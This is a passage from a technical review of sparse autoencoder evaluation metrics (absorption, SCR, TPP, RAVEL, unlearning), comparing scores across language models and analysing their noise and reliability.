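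| 9 | 0.056 | 0.050 | 22 | 0.122 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.071 | 0.054 | 23 | 0.112 | 0.116 |
| 11 | 0.106 | 0.092 | 24 | 0.141 | 0.193 |
| 12 | 0.099 | 0.084 | 25 | 0.172 | 0.193 |

The fraction averages 0.067 over both layers 0 to 8 and layers 9 to 17, and 0.121 over the remaining layers. The original measure would have missed the high scores in the last eight layers.

The fraction can differ sharply between neighboring layers. It falls from 0.134 at layer 13 to 0.033 at layer 14, although both SAEs explain about 87% of the variance. One layer is unlikely to change the model's knowledge of spelling that much, so the cause is more likely a difference between the SAEs, such as their L0 or which latents they happened to learn. In a comparison of two language models at roughly half depth, choosing layer 14 instead of 13 could change the result fourfold, which is another reason to compare models at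 several depths.

The two scores shouldn't be mixed because they use different criteria. A fully absorbed token scores 1 under the formula, so if the criteria were the same, the share of such tokens could never exceed the average fraction. In ten of the 26 layers, the share is higher than the average fraction.

The absorption fraction and full absorption score can also rank SAEs in opposite orders. In the 2025 study of compressed models, Gupte and colleagues evaluated SAEs on a pruned Gemma-2-2B at layer 12. The original residual-stream SAE had an absorption fraction of 0.106 and a full score of 0.102. An SAE trained from scratch on the pruned model had a fraction of 0.355 but a full score of only 0.001. It also averaged 2.4 main latents per letter, compared with 1.2 for the original. Perhaps many latents each carried a little information about the letter, which would raise the fraction without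 any one latent dominating.

For the original SAE, the standard deviation of the fraction across the 26 letters was 0.103, nearly as large as the average. Treating the letters as a random sample gives a standard error of about 0.02 for the average. Comparing two SAEs letter by letter would remove some of this variation.

### Differences between larger models

For larger models, the pruning study by Gupte and colleagues reports averages over the layers with available SAEs:

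| Language model | Fraction | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.084 | 0.075 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.100 | 0.065 |
| Mistral-7B (three layers) | 0.429 | 0.415 |

The larger Gemma model does worse than the smaller one on absorption fraction but better on full absorption, so there is no clear effect of size. Mistral-7B's absorption fraction is more than four times Gemma-2-9B's, although the two models are similar in size. Mistral-7B's SAEs come from a different release, and with only three layers tested, the effect of the language model cannot be separated from that of the training recipe.

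Results for Gemma-2-2B alone vary almost as widely. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) reports absorption scores of 36.3% at layer 10 and 33.1% at layer 14, compared with 7.1% and 3.3% in the pruning study. The SAEs with the higher scores explained only about 17% of the variance, while the others explained 87%. Scores also vary with the activation site. At layer 12 of the pruned model, Gupte and colleagues measured 0.345 for an SAE on the output of the layer's feed-forward network, more than three times the score on the residual stream. An absorption score is therefore hard to interpret without the SAE's site, L0 and reconstruction quality.

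A lower score doesn't always mean a better dictionary, either. When Gupte and colleagues removed half the weights of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the average fraction fell slightly on both models with all three pruning methods they tried. The clearest case is layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B under the crudest method, which deletes the smallest weights. The fraction fell from 0.172 to 0.076, an apparent improvement, while explained variance dropped from 86% to 72%. One possible reason is that pruning changed which tokens the probe could read. Reporting the number of tokens that pass would help test this.

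### Width and sparsity

Absorption varies more consistently with SAE width than between models. In SAEBench's own suite on Gemma-2-2B, Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption worsened from 4k to 16k to 65k latents in every architecture, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. The Gemma Scope results, which cover three layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B at widths of up to about a million latents, show the same trend. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) reports that absorption also rises with SAE capacity on Qwen-2.5-3B.

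A wider SAE has more room for specific latents such as the one for "short", which may explain why its autointerp score improves while its absorption gets worse.

Absorption also tends to be worse at low L0, where training most strongly favors using fewer active latents. But raising L0 can make latents less precise. Chanin and colleagues found that the first-letter latents of sparse SAEs rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many right ones, while those of dense SAEs missed few right words but fired on many wrong ones. They found absorption in every SAE they tested on a language model and concluded that adjusting width or L0 wouldn't remove it.

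It is less clear whether width and L0 have the same effects on small models. Karvonen and colleagues report that absorption followed substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M than on Gemma-2-2B. A flat or irregular curve on Pythia could mean that its SAEs absorb features differently, or that the probes are too inaccurate to measure absorption reliably. Checking probe accuracy for each letter would help distinguish these explanations.

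### The gap for GPT-2 small

There appears to be no published absorption score for GPT-2 small that is comparable to the Gemma figures. Gupte and colleagues (2025) studied both models, but they compared the GPT-2 SAEs only by reconstruction loss and ran the absorption test only on Gemma-2-2B. Chanin's audit scored a GPT-2 SAE on much of SAEBench but left out absorption because it diagnoses one particular failure instead of overall quality. The audit therefore gives no figure for the absorption score's reseed noise either.

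*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304 latents. They share a training recipe, and their L0 stays between 35 and 44, so they could be used to test whether absorption grows with width on this model.

GPT-2 small is far below the 2-billion-parameter limit in SAEBench's warning, so a researcher would first need to check how accurately the probes identify each letter. The fairest test set for a comparison with Gemma would be words that are single tokens in both vocabularies and that both models' probes classify correctly. This would remove differences in vocabulary and in which words pass the probe, though accidental overlaps would still be larger on GPT-2.

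## Scoring concept disentanglement

Disentanglement concerns whether a researcher can change one concept through its latents without disturbing others, whereas absorption concerns a single concept whose latent misses some of its cases. SCR and TPP measure how setting latents to zero affects classifiers that take the model's activations as input. RAVEL measures how editing latents changes the language model's own answers.

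### Removing gender from a profession classifier

SCR grew out of a debiasing method called SHIFT, in which a person inspects the latents that drive a classifier and deletes those that are irrelevant to its task. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, automated the method and turned it into a score. Their main example uses short biographies with labels for profession and gender:

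1. Train a linear classifier to tell professors from nurses on a biased set, in which every professor is male and every nurse is female. The classifier can rely on profession, gender or both.
2. Train a second classifier to recognize gender, and rank the SAE's latents by how much each contributes to it.
3. Set the top N latents to zero and run the first classifier on a balanced set, with men and women in both professions.
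4. Measure how much its accuracy on profession has risen.

The ranking uses an attribution score. For latent $i$ with decoder direction $d_i$, and a gender classifier with weights $w$, it is

$$I_i=(d_i\cdot w)\,(\bar z_i^{+}-\bar z_i^{-})$$

where $\bar z_i^{+}$ and $\bar z_i^{-}$ are the latent's average activations on biographies of women and of men. A latent that moves the classifier's output by 0.5 per unit of activation, and averages 3 on women and 1 on men, gets a score of 1.0. A latent that moves the output by 0.9 per unit but averages 2 on both gets zero. Sparse probing uses only the second factor, so it can pick a latent whose direction has little to do with the concept.

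SAEBench adds the SAE's reconstruction error back after zeroing the latents. If $L$ is the set of zeroed latents, the classifier reads

$$x'=\Big(\hat x-\sum_{i\in L} z_i d_i\Big)+(x-\hat x)=x-\sum_{i\in L} z_i d_i$$

The reconstruction $\hat x$ cancels out, so a poor reconstruction doesn't directly lower the score. Unlike autointerp and sparse probing scores, the score depends on the decoder directions. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of the 16k Gemma SAE, its SCR score fell from 0.208 to −0.002.

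The score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves:

$$S_{\text{SCR}}=\frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}}$$

$A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased classifier's accuracy before the deletion, $A_{\text{abl}}$ is its accuracy afterwards, and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on unbiased data. A score of 1 means deleting the latents raised the biased classifier's accuracy to $A_{\text{oracle}}$, and a negative score means the deletion lowered its accuracy.

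SAEBench averages over eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions, with gender as the unwanted cue. The other four are pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, where the unwanted cue is whether the review is positive. The main results in the SAEBench paper come from deleting 20 latents, while Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting.

### A denominator that depends on the model

Suppose that deleting ten latents raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70 in each of two models. If the best possible accuracy is 0.95 in one and 0.80 in the other, the scores are

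$$\frac{0.70-0.60}{0.95-0.60}=0.29 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.70-0.60}{0.80-0.60}=0.50$$

The accuracy gain is the same, but the model that represents professions less well gets the higher score. That is reasonable for measuring how much of the possible gain each SAE achieved, but it doesn't mean that the second SAE separates gender from profession better.

The starting accuracy also depends on the model. In the balanced set, gender and profession point to the same answer for half of the texts and to opposite answers for the other half. When they conflict, any answer is right about one and wrong about the other, so the classifier's accuracies on profession and gender can't add up to more than 1.5. The biased classifiers in the 2024 experiments were almost exactly at this limit, but they divided it differently:

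| Language model | Pair | Gender, before | Profession, before | Gender, after | Profession, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | Professor, nurse | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-70M | Architect, journalist | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Professor, nurse | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Architect, journalist | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

The "after" columns show the best result from any SAE. On Pythia-70M, the classifiers relied mostly on gender, so Karvonen and colleagues deleted gender latents, and accuracy on profession rose. On Gemma-2-2B, the classifiers relied mostly on profession, which left little room to improve accuracy on profession, so the researchers deleted profession latents and measured the rise in accuracy on gender. The results therefore show how well SAEs isolate gender on Pythia and profession on Gemma. Anyone comparing SCR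 scores across models should state which concept's latents were deleted.

The classifier's training settings can also shift this balance. With a large batch size on Gemma, the classifier's accuracy on gender fell below 55%, barely above guessing. A classifier that hardly uses the unwanted cue makes the denominator small and the score unstable. If $A_{\text{base}}$ is 0.90 and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ is 0.94, one percentage point of accuracy changes the score by 0.25, and the standard error of an accuracy measured on 1,000 texts is about one point. Karvonen and colleagues chose pairs for which the biased classifier reached at least 0.6 on both labels to avoid such cases. The same pairs may not pass on another language model, so it is worth checking them on each model added to a comparison.

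### SCR scores at each model size

Chanin ran SCR five times on each of the four published SAEs. These are the mean scores for different numbers of deleted latents:

| Language model | Latents in SAE | 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32k | 0.064 | 0.128 | 0.181 | 0.231 | 0.250 | 0.222 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16k | 0.132 | 0.287 | 0.363 | 0.410 | 0.347 | 0.302 |
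| Gemma-2-2B | 65k | 0.048 | 0.174 | 0.263 | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.351 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32k | 0.045 | 0.121 | 0.163 | 0.182 | 0.227 | 0.241 |

With ten latents deleted, the scores of the two Gemma SAEs differ by 0.113, although they share a language model, a layer and an architecture. That is more than twice the gap between GPT-2 small and the 65k Gemma SAE, and about 70% of the gap between GPT-2 small and the 16k Gemma SAE. Changing the SAE width therefore changes the score about as much as changing the language model does. The largest and smallest models also have nearly the same score, so model size doesn't explain the order.

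The apparent size of the model's effect depends on how one matches SAE widths. On a log scale, 32k is halfway between 16k and 65k, so a 32k Gemma SAE might score about 0.23, roughly 0.10 above GPT-2's. But in latents per activation dimension, GPT-2's SAE is closest to the 65k Gemma SAE, which scores only 0.046 higher. Llama's is closest to the 16k Gemma SAE, and the gap between them is 0.166.

Wider SAEs may score lower because they split a concept among more latents, so deleting ten removes less of it. The Gemma scores fit this explanation, since the wider SAE falls well behind with ten deletions but catches up by 100. A simpler possibility is that ten latents are a smaller share of a larger dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues examined this possibility in SAEBench's own suite by varying the number of deletions from 5 to 500, and most architectures still did worse at the larger width. They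 conclude that feature splitting or absorption is probably involved.

Deleting a fixed number of latents may also put larger language models at a disadvantage. In the 2024 experiments, Karvonen and colleagues had to delete more latents on larger models before SAEs differed significantly. They consider the right number an open problem, because nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should use for a concept. Reporting scores across the full range of deletion counts is safer than reporting a score for just one, especially because the GPT-2 small SAE scores higher than the 65k Gemma SAE with two deletions but much lower with 20.

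### Damaging one profession's classifier

SCR needs texts with two labels that a researcher can deliberately correlate, and few datasets have them. TPP works with any dataset that sorts texts into several classes. In SAEBench, one set of classes is five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker), and another is five Amazon product categories.

The software trains a yes-or-no classifier for each profession. It then finds the latents that contribute most to the accountant classifier, sets them to zero and measures the accuracy of all five classifiers. It repeats this for every profession. If $A_j$ is the normal accuracy of classifier $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ is its accuracy after the deletion of profession $i$'s latents, the score is

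$$S_{\text{TPP}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,(A_i-A_{i,i})-\operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j-A_{i,j})$$

The first term is the damage to the intended classifier and the second is the damage to the others. The SAEBench paper prints the formula with the opposite sign, but published scores are positive for good SAEs, as they are here.

Suppose that deleting the accountant latents lowers the accountant classifier's accuracy from 0.92 to 0.80 and that of the other four from 0.92 to 0.91 on average. Accountants then contribute 0.12 − 0.01 = 0.11. If the deleted latents represented professional work in general, all five accuracies might fall by 0.12 and the contribution would be zero, as it would if the deletion affected none of them. A low TPP score can therefore mean that the latents are too broad or that they have too little effect, and reporting the accountant drop and the average drop of the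 others separately would show which.

These are Chanin's mean TPP scores on the same four SAEs:

| Language model | Latents in SAE | 2 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32k | 0.005 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.088 | 0.147 | 0.337 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16k | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.069 | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.400 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65k | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.045 | 0.094 | 0.157 | 0.345 |
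| Llama-3.1-8B | 32k | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.026 | 0.045 | 0.062 | 0.127 |

With ten deletions, the intended classifier loses only two to four percentage points more than the others. The two Gemma SAEs differ by 0.012, which is again more than the 0.004 between the GPT-2 small SAE and the 65k Gemma SAE. The latter pair score almost the same at every number of deletions, although Gemma has about 20 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. The Llama SAE is the outlier, with little more than a third of GPT-2's score at 500 deletions. This could be because larger models need more deletions, but a single SAE from a different release can't establish that.

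TPP has no denominator to adjust for the classifiers' initial accuracy. If half of the test texts belong to the class, a classifier that starts at 0.95 accuracy can lose 0.45 before it falls to chance, while one that starts at 0.75 can lose only 0.25. This should favor models that represent the classes well, but Karvonen and colleagues found higher TPP scores for SAEs trained on a randomly initialized copy of Pythia-1B than for SAEs trained on Pythia-1B itself. They warn that this comparison is misleading because the random copy's classifiers are less accurate. The random copy's scores may be higher because a weak classifier classifies many texts by a narrow margin, so a small change in the activations flips its answers.

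Dense SAEs can also get high TPP scores without having learned anything. In the 2024 experiments, an untrained ReLU SAE on Gemma-2-2B did relatively well. It had about 9,000 active latents per token, almost four times the activation's 2,304 dimensions, and Karvonen and colleagues think this density explains the result. Chanin's random SAE, with an L0 of about 125, scored only 0.002, which fits that explanation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that SAEs with an L0 above 400 get high TPP scores because sparser SAEs have to combine several concepts in one latent, but high density may raise the scores by itself.

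Both tests originally had an optional filter for the deleted latents, in which the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the examples that most strongly activated each latent and rated how closely the latent related to the concept. Scores with and without this filter correlated at 0.81 for SCR and 0.88 for TPP, so SAEBench leaves it out to save time and money. Because of the audit's results, Chanin advises against using either score to evaluate SAEs.

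### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL, short for Resolving Attribute–Value Entanglements in Language Models, tests whether an SAE has separate latents for different facts about the same thing. The aim is to make the language model answer that Paris is in Japan but still answer that people in Paris speak French.

The software encodes the activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo" and copies some of Tokyo's latent values into Paris's. A mask $m$, with one entry per latent, determines which ones:

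$$z'=(1-m)\odot z_{\text{Paris}}+m\odot z_{\text{Tokyo}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so an entry of 1 takes Tokyo's value and an entry of 0 keeps Paris's. The decoder turns $z'$ into an activation vector, which replaces the original one, and the model completes the prompt. During training, the entries can lie between 0 and 1 so that they can be adjusted gradually, and the software then pushes them toward 0 or 1. For names with several tokens, the software replaces the activation vector only at the last token.

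The cause score is the share of prompts on which the edited attribute changes as intended, and the isolation score is the share on which another attribute stays the same. The result is their average:

$$S_{\text{RAVEL}}=\frac{\text{cause}+\text{isolation}}{2}$$

Copying every latent would change the country but usually the language too, giving a cause score near 1 and an isolation score near 0. Copying none would reverse those scores. In both cases the overall score is about 0.5 if the reconstruction is good, so the useful part of the scale starts there. A score can fall below 0.5 when the reconstruction is bad, because RAVEL, unlike SCR and TPP, doesn't add the reconstruction error back. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding the error back often lowered the score by about 0.02. With a shuffled decoder, the 16k Gemma SAE scored 0.290.

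The attributes in SAEBench are the country, continent and language of cities, and the country of birth, field and gender of Nobel laureates. The benchmark keeps the 500 entities and 90 prompt templates on which the model is most accurate, trains the mask on 7,000 examples and tests it on 3,000. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained a supervised method that learns its own directions for each attribute, which scored 0.87.

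| SAE on Gemma-2-2B | Cause | Isolation | RAVEL score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.655 | 0.736 | 0.696 |
| 65k | 0.676 | 0.736 | 0.706 |

Both SAEs score a little over halfway between the trivial score of 0.5 and the supervised method's 0.87. The wider SAE scores slightly higher here, but it does worse on SCR and TPP when ten latents are set to zero. Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few important latents can steer the model's answer even if many others also carry the fact, whereas setting latents to zero removes a concept completely only if every latent that carries it is included. This difference may explain the wider SAE's results. RAVEL's mask can also copy as many latents as it needs. RAVEL therefore shows whether training can find a set of latents that separates two facts, but not whether the set is small enough for a person to study.

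### An earlier RAVEL study of GPT-2 small

Chanin reports RAVEL scores only for the Gemma SAEs, because SAEBench's lists of entities and prompts are specific to Gemma-2-2B. Llama-3.1-8B also lacks such lists, so model size isn't the only reason they are missing. But they are harder to build for a small model, because the test can use only facts that the model reproduces correctly.

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) ran into this problem before SAEBench existed, in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*. They gave GPT-2 small five solved examples in each prompt and kept only cities that were a single token and whose country and continent the model knew. That left 40 cities, compared with SAEBench's 500 entities. Pairing every city with every city gave 1,600 edits for country and 1,600 for continent. They used 20% of these for testing.

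Chaudhary and Geiger tested Bloom's ReLU SAEs, OpenAI's TopK SAEs and two kinds from Apollo Research. Apollo trained one kind to preserve the model's predictions, and the other to preserve later layers' activations as well. As a baseline, they applied the same mask to the individual numbers in the residual stream, which they call neurons. As an upper reference, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that rotates the activation space until separate directions encode the country and the continent.

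| Layer | Edited attribute | Neurons | DAS | OpenAI | Bloom | Apollo, predictions only | Apollo, predictions and later layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Country | 71 | 94 | 73 | 43 | 54 | 59 |
| 1 | Continent | 72 | 96 | 73 | 45 | 52 | 57 |
| 5 | Country | 73 | 94 | 70 | 64 | 44 | 44 |
| 5 | Continent | 72 | 96 | 70 | 62 | 39 | 40 |

Scores are percentages. Only OpenAI's SAEs matched the neurons, and none of the SAEs came close to DAS. The DAS result shows that GPT-2 small keeps the two facts in separable directions, so the model doesn't explain the SAEs' lower scores. DAS works less well after layer 7, when the model has moved the information away from the city's token. A comparison between models would have to use layers before this happens in each model.

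The neuron baseline may not separate country from continent at all. At layer 1, the mask for editing the country copied 89% of the neurons. It changed the country as intended in 96% of tests but left the continent unchanged in only 46%. The mask for editing the continent copied 12% of the neurons. It left the country unchanged in 97% of tests but set the continent correctly in only 48%. If nearly half of the city pairs shared a continent, copying every neuron in the first case and none in the second would give similar figures. The trivial score here would then be about 72%, compared with 50% when the two entities differ in every attribute. OpenAI's SAEs show a similar pattern.

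Some of the lowest scores come from poor reconstruction. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the layer 1 activation with the reconstruction from Bloom's SAE, without editing it, the model got only 56% of countries and 47% of continents right. With OpenAI's SAE, it got 95% of both. One Apollo result is hard to explain. With the SAE that was also trained to preserve later layers, the model got about 1% of countries right after unedited reconstruction at layer 1, but 86% after an edit that passed through the same decoder.

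The study is good evidence that these early SAEs did not separate countries from continents on GPT-2 small, but it can't serve as the missing GPT-2 entry in SAEBench's results. OpenAI's 73% isn't comparable to the 0.706 on Gemma because it comes from 40 cities and two attributes, one of which normally determines the other. SAEBench later adopted the study's method of training a mask to choose the latents. Rebuilding SAEBench's test for GPT-2 small would require filtering entities and prompts again and using entities that both models know.

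### Why unlearning scores need a capable model

The stricter unlearning score measures whether suppressing latents makes a model fail questions about hazardous biology while it still answers questions on subjects such as geography and US history. The software first discards latents that fire too often on ordinary Wikipedia text. From the rest, it takes the 10 or 20 that fire most often on biology text and sets them to a negative value whenever they activate.

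SAEBench tries 16 combinations of settings for each SAE. It keeps those that preserve more than 99% accuracy on the unrelated questions, and reports the lowest biology accuracy among them. The biology and unrelated sets contain only questions that the unmodified model answers correctly in every order of the answer options. A question with four options has 24 orders, so a model almost never passes by guessing or by habitually choosing the first option.

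A model the size of GPT-2 small would probably have too few questions left for a meaningful score. Even Gemma-2-2B performed well enough on only one of the existing unlearning test sets. Chanin left the unlearning measure out of the audit because it requires chat models, while the other measures use base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions.

Scores can be uninformative even for larger models. Karvonen and colleagues found scores near zero at the latest layer they tested in both Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, whatever the width of the SAE. A score of zero may therefore reflect the choice of layer, and a missing score for a small model isn't evidence about the quality of its SAE.

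### Do small models represent professions too weakly?

Matryoshka does not lead on SCR on Pythia-160M, and Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the model representing professions and demographic attributes poorly. The evidence on professions and gender counts against this explanation. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that a classifier built on Pythia-70M, a model less than half the size, and trained on unbiased data distinguishes nurses from professors with 93% accuracy. In the 2024 experiments, the biased classifiers reached 0.91 on professors and nurses and 0.88 on architects and journalists after gender latents were deleted.

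Gender may be even easier, because much of the cue is in single words such as "she". In one comparison on Pythia-70M, Karvonen and colleagues report that deleting latents at the embedding alone, where the activation depends only on the token, raised the biased classifier's accuracy on profession from 59% to 86%. Deleting latents from SAEs at the embedding and throughout the next five layers raised it only to 88%.

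The explanation is more plausible for the Amazon reviews. Karvonen and colleagues did not run either test on the reviews with Pythia-70M, because classifiers on that model identified product categories poorly. Product categories make up half of SAEBench's SCR pairs, so weak results on them could hide a difference between architectures that appears in the biography results.

Three checks would help settle the question:

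- Report $A_{\text{base}}$ and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ for every pair on both models, and split the SCR results by dataset. If Matryoshka's lead is missing on Pythia even for professions that the model distinguishes well, weak representation can't be the reason.
- Delete the same concept's latents on both models. The difference could arise because the test removes gender on Pythia and profession on Gemma, and an architecture may isolate one better than the other.
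- Train the same SAEs on several sizes of Pythia, which share their training data. If the explanation is right, Matryoshka's lead should appear as $A_{\text{oracle}}$ rises, and it should shrink on Gemma for pairs of classes that Gemma distinguishes poorly.

The first check needs no new SAEs, only the accuracies that the software already computes to produce each score.

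## Checking whether a difference exceeds the noise

Matryoshka's lack of an SCR lead on Pythia-160M needs an explanation only if SCR scores are reliable enough to show one. Chanin, who also co-wrote SAEBench, tested the reliability of six of the suite's measures in the May 2026 audit. Chanin evaluated the same SAEs repeatedly to see how much scores vary by chance, tracked scores during training to see whether they rise as an SAE improves, and compared scores with true quality on artificial data with known features.

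| Test | SAEs | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat evaluation | Four published SAEs, five runs each | GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B (two SAEs), Llama-3.1-8B |
| Training, different architectures | Two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs, 1.5 billion tokens each | Gemma-2-2B |
| Training, variants of one architecture | Four Matryoshka variants with three training seeds each, 300 million tokens per run | Gemma-2-2B |
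| Artificial data | 35 SAEs of five architectures | None |

The audit includes GPT-2 small and Llama only in its repeat evaluations. It therefore shows how much GPT-2 scores vary by chance, but not whether a higher score means a better dictionary.

### Repeating the same evaluation

Evaluations involve random choices, such as which latents to sample for autointerp, so rerunning one with a different seed gives a slightly different score. The standard deviation over such runs is the reseed noise. Chanin turned off activation caching when measuring it, because runs that reuse stored activations aren't independent.

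Suppose a researcher evaluates two equally good SAEs once each. If each score has variance $\sigma^2$, the gap $\Delta$ between them has variance $2\sigma^2$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The researcher doesn't know $\sigma$, only an estimate $s$ from five runs. The ratio $\Delta/(s\sqrt{2})$ therefore follows a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which stays between −2.776 and 2.776 in 95% of cases. The minimum reliable difference is

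$$|\Delta|^{*}=2.776\,\sqrt{2}\,s\approx 3.93\,s$$

Applying this formula to Chanin's standard deviations gives the following minimum differences for two single runs:

| Measure | GPT-2 small, 32k | Gemma-2-2B, 16k | Gemma-2-2B, 65k | Llama-3.1-8B, 32k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.012 |
| Autointerp | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.035 | 0.012 |
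| SCR, 10 latents | 0.020 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 0.024 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.086 | 0.028 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.012 | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| RAVEL | – | 0.012 | 0.004 | – |

The smallest standard deviations are imprecise. The paper reports them to three decimals, so a minimum of 0.004 could be anything from 0.002 to 0.006.

For SCR with 500 deleted latents, GPT-2 small's minimum difference of 0.24 is larger than its mean score of 0.222. A single outlying run could explain this, since four identical scores and a fifth that is 0.13 lower would produce the same standard deviation. For TPP with ten latents on Gemma, the minimum difference also exceeds the mean score of both SAEs.

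Scores on GPT-2 small are not generally noisier than scores on Gemma. With only five runs, the true noise could be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, and two such estimates have to differ by a factor of about 3.1 before the difference is reliable. By that standard, TPP is the only shared measure in the table on which the noise differs reliably between GPT-2 small and the 65k Gemma SAE. Chanin still recommends measuring the noise on the SAEs being compared, because it varies up to about twofold between SAEs.

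Part of the noise in autointerp scores comes from the choice of latents. Using the same 1,000 latents in every run reduced the standard deviation on the 65k Gemma SAE from 0.004 to 0.002. Two different SAEs have no latents in common, so the practical way to reduce this noise when comparing them is to sample more latents from each.

Averaging several runs also helps. With $S$ runs of each SAE, the minimum difference becomes

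$$|\Delta|^{*}_{S}=t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{S}}$$

where $s$ now pools the runs of both SAEs. This gives $2.27\,s$ for three runs each and $1.46\,s$ for five. Chanin's paper gives approximate values of $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, which are too small for its own formula. With these multipliers, a researcher would find a difference between equally good SAEs about 12% and 15% of the time instead of 5%.

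Suppose two GPT-2 SAEs have one-latent probing scores that differ by 0.012, with a standard deviation of 0.006. The minimum difference is 0.024 with one run each and 0.014 with three, so neither is enough runs, although three would appear to be enough with a multiplier of 1.6. Five runs each are enough because they lower the minimum to 0.009. Chanin's repeat evaluations took about 40 hours on an H100, a data-center graphics card, or roughly two hours for each run of all the measures on one SAE.

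A researcher comparing many SAEs needs a stricter threshold. Seven architectures make 21 pairs, so on average about one pair would pass the 95% test even if all seven were equally good.

### Artificial data with known features

A perfectly repeatable score can still be a poor guide to quality. An SAE's width is one example, since it is the same every time someone counts it. Checking a score against true quality requires known features, which aren't available for a language model.

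Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, solve this by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features:

$$x=b+\sum_{i=1}^{16{,}384} c_i\,d_i$$

Each feature has a direction $d_i$ of length 1 in a 768-dimensional space, the activation size of GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. The strength $c_i$ is zero unless the feature fires, and about 34 features fire at once. A few features are common and most are rare. The generator arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees, where a feature can fire only if its parent does and at most one child of each parent can fire. These trees imitate hierarchies such as "dog" and "bird" under "animal", which lead to absorption. The features also overlap, because 768 dimensions can't hold 16,384 perpendicular directions. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbor is about 0.15.

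They measure true quality in two ways. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs latents with features one to one, choosing the pairing with the greatest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosine similarity between their directions. F1 measures whether each latent fires when its closest feature does. The SAEs have fewer latents (4,096) than there are features, because the same is presumably true of SAEs for language models.

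Matryoshka SAEs did best on both measures, despite relatively poor reconstruction. Their best F1 was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for supervised probes trained on the same activations. JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored similarly.

Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next, had the best reconstruction but scored poorly on MCC and F1. They explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more. Because the true features are known here, this is strong evidence that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better dictionary.

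The ranking of the architectures mostly stayed the same when the researchers changed how strongly features were correlated, how often they fired and how deep the hierarchy was. But when firing strengths varied widely, the plain ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty had the highest MCC, so a ranking can depend on the statistics of the activations.

### How well probing tracks true quality

Chanin used the same artificial data to test sparse probing on 92 yes-or-no tasks. Some ask whether a particular feature is firing, while others ask about a combination, such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". Combinations stand in for human concepts that don't match a single direction in the model. As a control, some tasks use only rare features that an SAE with 4,096 latents probably hasn't learned. These are the rank correlations between probing accuracy and MCC over the 35 trained SAEs:

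| Task | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One common feature | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Combination of common features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| Combination of common and rare features | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| One rare feature (control) | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Probing scores correlate with SAE quality for combinations of features as well as for single features, and the control correlations are low, as they should be. But at a correlation of 0.70, probing would put roughly a quarter of all pairs of SAEs in the wrong order. The best k also depends on the task. If professions and news topics are combinations of features, the usual one-latent score predicts quality less well than the top row suggests.

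The correlations with F1 are lower, at 0.31 for one common feature and one latent. A probe has an adjustable cut-off, so it doesn't penalize a latent for firing weakly on the wrong inputs, but F1 does.

Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the six measures because of its low noise and its behavior during training. But the audit provides no evidence on whether sae-probes, autointerp or RAVEL tracks true quality, because all three need real text, which artificial activations can't reproduce.

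### The case against SCR and TPP

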